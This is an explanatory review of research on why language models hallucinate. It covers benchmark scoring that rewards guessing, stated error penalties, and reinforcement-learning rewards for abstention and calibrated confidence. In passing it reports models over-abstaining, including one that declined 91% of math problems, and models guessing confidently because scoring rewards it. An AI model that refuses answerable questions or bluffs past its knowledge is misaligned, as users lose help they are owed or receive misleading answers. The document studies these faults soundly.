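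These figures are a sharp change for Google. VentureBeat reported that Google's models had hallucination rates of 88% and 85% on the earlier version of the test, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. The new questions can't plausibly explain a fall from above 80% to 11% or less, so the newer models probably abstain much more. The published scores don't show which change in training caused this.

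Anthropic's models have come to depend more on accuracy for their scores. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's score to leading accuracy rather than few hallucinations. Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the score isn't entirely its own. The system cards Anthropic publishes with its models include a "net score" on factual questions, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

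*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own evaluation, responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The update also made answers shorter and more direct. Shorter answers make fewer claims and have fewer chances to contain an error, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to knowing when to abstain.

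### What the main rankings still reward

AA-Omniscience is a dedicated test of the kind that Kalai and colleagues consider insufficient on its own. But Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations into a single ranking.

The share is small, however. In the index's current version, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucinations 5%. In version 4, according to VentureBeat, each had a weight of 6.25%. The change makes guessing more attractive. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more guess now raises its expected index score when the guess has more than a one-in-two chance of being right, compared with more than two in three under the old weights.

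Artificial Analysis's published scoring rules for the other eight evaluations list no credit for abstaining. In HLE-Diamond, a revised set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the prompt asks models for a confidence figure, but the index counts only whether the first answer is correct. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, is graded pass or fail. Some newer tests punish errors more severely. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark outside the index, gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This removes the reward for careless work, but a model that declined the task would also get zero.

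A model can therefore lead the index while often answering wrongly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 took first place with a score of 61, although its hallucination rate had risen to 50% because it tended to answer more often when uncertain. If the scoring argument is right, leaderboards will reward this behavior. It is unknown whether Anthropic trained the model with the leaderboard in mind.

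### Do benchmarks cause the guessing?

Any effect of benchmarks on guessing is indirect, as OpenAI concedes, and works through what developers choose to train and release. In the blog post, Kalai and colleagues call the pressure from accuracy-only scoreboards "one reason" why advanced models still hallucinate. Developers publish benchmark results in their own reports, which suggests that the scores matter to them. But the survey covers only how benchmarks grade, and it contains no evidence about how laboratories reward models in training or decide which ones to release.

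Public leaderboards alone don't easily explain the differences between models. In November 2025 all developers faced much the same rankings, yet the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5. Differences in the companies' training must account for much of that gap. The later fall in Google's rates and OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini also show that a developer can make models abstain before the main leaderboards change. The leaderboards may put developers at a disadvantage if their models abstain, but they don't force developers to build models that guess.

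Another possible explanation is that post-training often rewards the answers people prefer, and people may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, particularly when they can't check it. GPT-4 lost calibration during reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation, but rewards for correct answers could equally explain it. LMArena, a popular leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, without an answer key. VentureBeat noted that Gemini 3 led much of LMArena at a time when Google's models had unusually high hallucination rates. One example is weak evidence, but if users' preferences are a major cause of hallucination, penalizing wrong answers on benchmarks would not remove that cause.

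*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) also gives evidence that some hallucinations come from a failure to recognize ignorance. It traces the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and identifies a group of features, or patterns of internal activity, that lead the model to decline questions by default. Other features, which become active for familiar names, suppress this default. When asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model said it didn't know who he was. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, it claimed that he played chess. Such errors can also occur without intervention. The model recognized the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and, when asked for one of his papers, named one he hadn't written.

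This account and the one about incentives can both be true, since rewards during training may set how much familiarity is needed to override the default. But the two accounts differ on what a model does when it hallucinates. In Observation 1, the test-taker has some estimate of its chances and guesses because guessing raises its expected score. In the Karpathy case, the model recognized the name and answered without having the fact. A penalty for wrong answers would help there only if training could teach the model to distinguish recognizing a name from having the fact.

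Results from AA-Omniscience hint that instructions alone aren't enough to make models abstain when they should. The prompt told every model that abstaining was better than being wrong, yet GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Either training had made it tend to answer despite the instruction, or it often failed to detect that it was likely to be wrong. A published score can't distinguish between these explanations, because the wrong answers look the same in both cases.

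## Experiments: what happens when wrong answers cost points

Kalai and colleagues suggest building an error penalty into existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench by adding one instruction to each question. Under this instruction, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

### How a penalty sets a threshold

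If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, where a mistake costs 3 points, an answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. One that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 0 is ordinary binary grading.

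Rewarding abstention can create the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) converts a score U on the penalty scale into a score R = t + (1−t)U. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, so at t = 0.75 "I don't know" earns 0.75. The best choice on each question is the same on both scales. The scales can rank models differently only if a benchmark mixes thresholds, because the reward scale gives less weight to questions with higher thresholds.

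Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviorally calibrated if, at any stated confidence threshold, it gives the most useful response that meets it. For example, a model unsure of an exact birthday might say "sometime in autumn". The model doesn't have to report a probability, and an auditor can check its calibration by comparing its accuracy and error rates across thresholds.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into two tests. A model's accuracy on the questions it answers should be at least t. On the questions it declines, the accuracy it would have had by answering should be below t. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who had earlier put penalties into prompts.)

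Both tests use averages, so a model can pass them and still make poor decisions. Suppose t is 0.75 and a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 60% chance on the rest. If it answers everything, it gets 77.5% right and passes. The penalized score is the better check, because it averages only 0.1 when the model answers everything and 0.4 when it abstains on the harder half.

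### The experiment in *Nature*

The *Nature* version of the paper tests the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the full SimpleQA test. (*Reproducing the experiments*, a guide to the authors' code, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2.) Each model answered with and without a filter that asks every question twice and outputs "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. The filter catches many guesses because a model that invents a birthday will often invent a different one the second time.

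Under the open rubric, the prompt stated a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. The closed-rubric answers couldn't depend on the penalty, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them at each level.

With a closed rubric and no penalty, the filter cut Gemini's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok's from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Under the open rubrics, it raised the score at every penalty. Kalai and his co-authors take this as evidence that the scoring determines whether a method of reducing hallucinations counts as an improvement.

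That is right about the scoring, but the experiment gives less support for telling models the penalty. At a stated penalty of zero, the filter picks the better of two disagreeing answers instead of abstaining, so the gain comes from having a second attempt. At a penalty of 1, the deduction alone is enough to make the filter worthwhile. It raises the score even on the closed-rubric answers, which came from models that weren't told the penalty, and to do so it only has to remove more wrong answers than right ones.

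Stating the rule is more useful for comparing OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. Under the closed rubric, o4-mini had the higher accuracy because GPT-5-mini abstained so often. With instructions to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The lead is small, about 70 questions, but rescoring the closed-rubric answers could not have revealed it, because they didn't include guesses for the questions GPT-5-mini had skipped.

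GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points when it guessed on the 63% of questions it had previously declined. If its other answers stayed about as accurate, it got roughly 9% of the declined questions right, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

Some evaluators already give this kind of instruction. When the research group Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, it tells models in the prompt that this is "a guessing game, not a test" and that errors carry no penalty.

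### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Without the filter, all four frontier models scored below zero at the stated penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a model beats always abstaining only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold. The four models were therefore right on fewer than 75% of their attempts at a penalty of 3, and on fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. They may have become more cautious as the penalty rose, but they still attempted too many questions to break even.

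Other tests of stated penalties had similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests a range of models on school mathematics, graduate-level science and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The models kept answering almost everything, even when penalties were so high that the best policy was to abstain on most questions. Their decisions were close to the best policy at penalties of up to 5 but got abruptly worse from 10 upward. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, likewise call frontier models "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

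An open rubric therefore measures an ability that models mostly lacked when these researchers tested them. That is a reason to use one, since a benchmark that every model passes gives developers nothing to improve. But it also means adding a sentence to the prompt won't help users much until developers train models to act on it.

### Rewarding abstention in training

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two rewards that differ only in how they treat abstention. Both give 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for "I don't know", while the ternary reward gives 0. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, on questions from one benchmark and tested the models on that benchmark and three others, with and without retrieved documents.

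These are the averages over the four benchmarks:

| Model | Documents | Wrong, binary reward | Wrong, ternary reward | Right, binary reward | Right, ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 63.3% | 20.5% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | 47.7% | 18.8% | 52.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 70.6% | 12.9% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 50.1% | 14.6% | 47.9% | 37.6% |

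This is the most direct evidence that the grading rule can cause guessing, because the models, questions and training algorithm stayed the same. Under the binary reward, abstention fell almost to zero. The ternary reward removed three to eight wrong answers for every right one lost. The models still lost a considerable number of right answers, more than a third in the case of Qwen without documents.

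Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. On the main benchmark, Llama's abstentions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, and its errors fell from 19.4% to 15.8%. The researchers call this excessive abstention because accuracy fell by about 6 points. But under these rewards, abstaining is better than giving any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. Judging by the totals, about 63% of the extra withheld answers would have been right, so withholding them was roughly the correct response to the reward. Whether a model abstains too much depends on the confidence threshold for answering. With a penalty of 3 per error, this model would score slightly above zero, and the model trained with the neutral reward would score slightly below.

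Some abstention is excessive at any sensible threshold. Wei and colleagues trained Llama to imitate "I don't know" on every question it had failed in all 256 attempts. On grade-school mathematics, a subject outside that training, the model declined 91% of problems and got only 2.4% right. The model trained with the ternary reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a similar fault on individual questions, where a model sometimes said "I don't know" to questions it answered correctly on most other attempts.

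Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain before it has learned to answer. The algorithm in most of these studies, GRPO, samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard question, the group may contain only errors and abstentions, in which case training reinforces the abstentions. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in which such groups dominate early training and accuracy stalls or falls. Once a group contains only abstentions, all its scores are equal and the model learns nothing more from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. The proposed scoring rule identifies the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

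One remedy is to penalize needless abstentions. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained on both answerable and unanswerable questions became much too cautious when there was no penalty for declining answerable ones. Adding the penalty restored much of its accuracy, but the model then recognized fewer of the unanswerable questions.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also report its confidence and let someone else decide whether to use the answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that value. A wrong answer therefore scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10% confidence.

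If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This may no longer hold if a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, because a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence then scores 0, while an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right scores about −0.3 on average.

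On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with a binary reward and 0.03 with the new reward. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the new reward, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the new reward's gap was 0.21, which is less than half the binary reward's but still large. The binary-reward model was worse calibrated on these datasets than the base model, whose gap was 0.40. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that rewarding only correct answers encourages overconfidence.

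Wu, Liu and colleagues used a closely related reward to train a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, its accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after training with a binary reward, and its calibration gap fell from 0.56 to 0.18. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did, although GPT-5 solved far more problems.

They then tested the model on SimpleQA without further training. Its calibration gap fell from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's but still very poor. They concluded that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The model had learned to be less overconfident about facts, but it still couldn't reliably recognize which ones it knew.

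### One model for every threshold

Kalai and colleagues' case for stating the threshold depends on one model being able to adapt to every threshold. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to train such a model, using the preprint's instruction and random values of t, but it abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It also declined too many questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers lose no points. Mohamadi, Wang and Li had more success by training a separate model for each penalty than by training one adjustable model, and argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every preference.

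*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in GRPO that divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's responses are wrong and half are abstentions. At t = 0.5 the raw scores are −1 and 0, and at t = 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides, both pairs become −1 and +1, so the model can't learn from them that errors are worse at the higher threshold. Only groups that also contain a correct answer preserve the difference, and these are rare.

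He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training, because a few very large penalties would otherwise dominate it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and raised accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When told to answer everything, the model was about as accurate as one trained with a binary reward. So the earlier failure came from the training method, not from a limit on what one model can learn.

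The model still missed its target at the top of the range, where it should have been right at least 90% of the time. The worst results were on tests of factual recall, the kind of question Kalai and colleagues began with. On SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, both this model and a larger one with 30 billion parameters had average scores below zero across thresholds. Both did better than models trained with binary rewards, but always abstaining would have scored higher. The training data combined mathematics with HotpotQA, so training on factual recall might help, but He and colleagues did not test this.

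### Users, costs and the limits of three categories

Wei Xing objects that users would leave a chatbot that often said "I don't know". The proposal doesn't require frequent abstention, since a developer could choose a low threshold for casual use and a high one for medical questions. SimpleQA also exaggerates how often a model would abstain, because its questions are deliberately hard. Still, none of these experiments measured how users react, and a company that fears losing customers may prefer a model that guesses, regardless of how benchmarks score it.

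Xing also objects that estimating confidence takes extra computation. The filter in the *Nature* experiment does, because it needs at least two answers to every question. Training can greatly reduce this extra computation. Damani and colleagues' model used an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA question when it reasoned about its uncertainty, compared with 92 for the binary-reward model. Without that reasoning it used 113, and its calibration gap was still only 0.09. The model from He and colleagues abstains directly, without a second answer or a separate confidence estimate.

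Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold. A developer can set one in the system message, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. Otherwise the model relies on whatever caution it learned in training. An open rubric doesn't measure that, so closed-rubric tests that count errors separately are still needed to show how a model behaves without a stated threshold. The best penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user.

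"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also calls its division of answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but says it is better than a division into only right and wrong. The three categories treat a date that is wrong by one day like one that is wrong by a century, and a biography with one error like one that is entirely made up. They leave out useful responses to uncertainty, such as hedging, omitting a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant.

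Wu, Liu and colleagues had the model give a full solution with a confidence for each step, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. They had no labels for individual steps, so they trained the model on whether its final answer was right, using the lowest step confidence as its confidence in the whole solution. After training, the model gave a correct step higher confidence than an incorrect one about 79% of the time, up from 62%. Its stated confidence was still off by about 26 percentage points on average.
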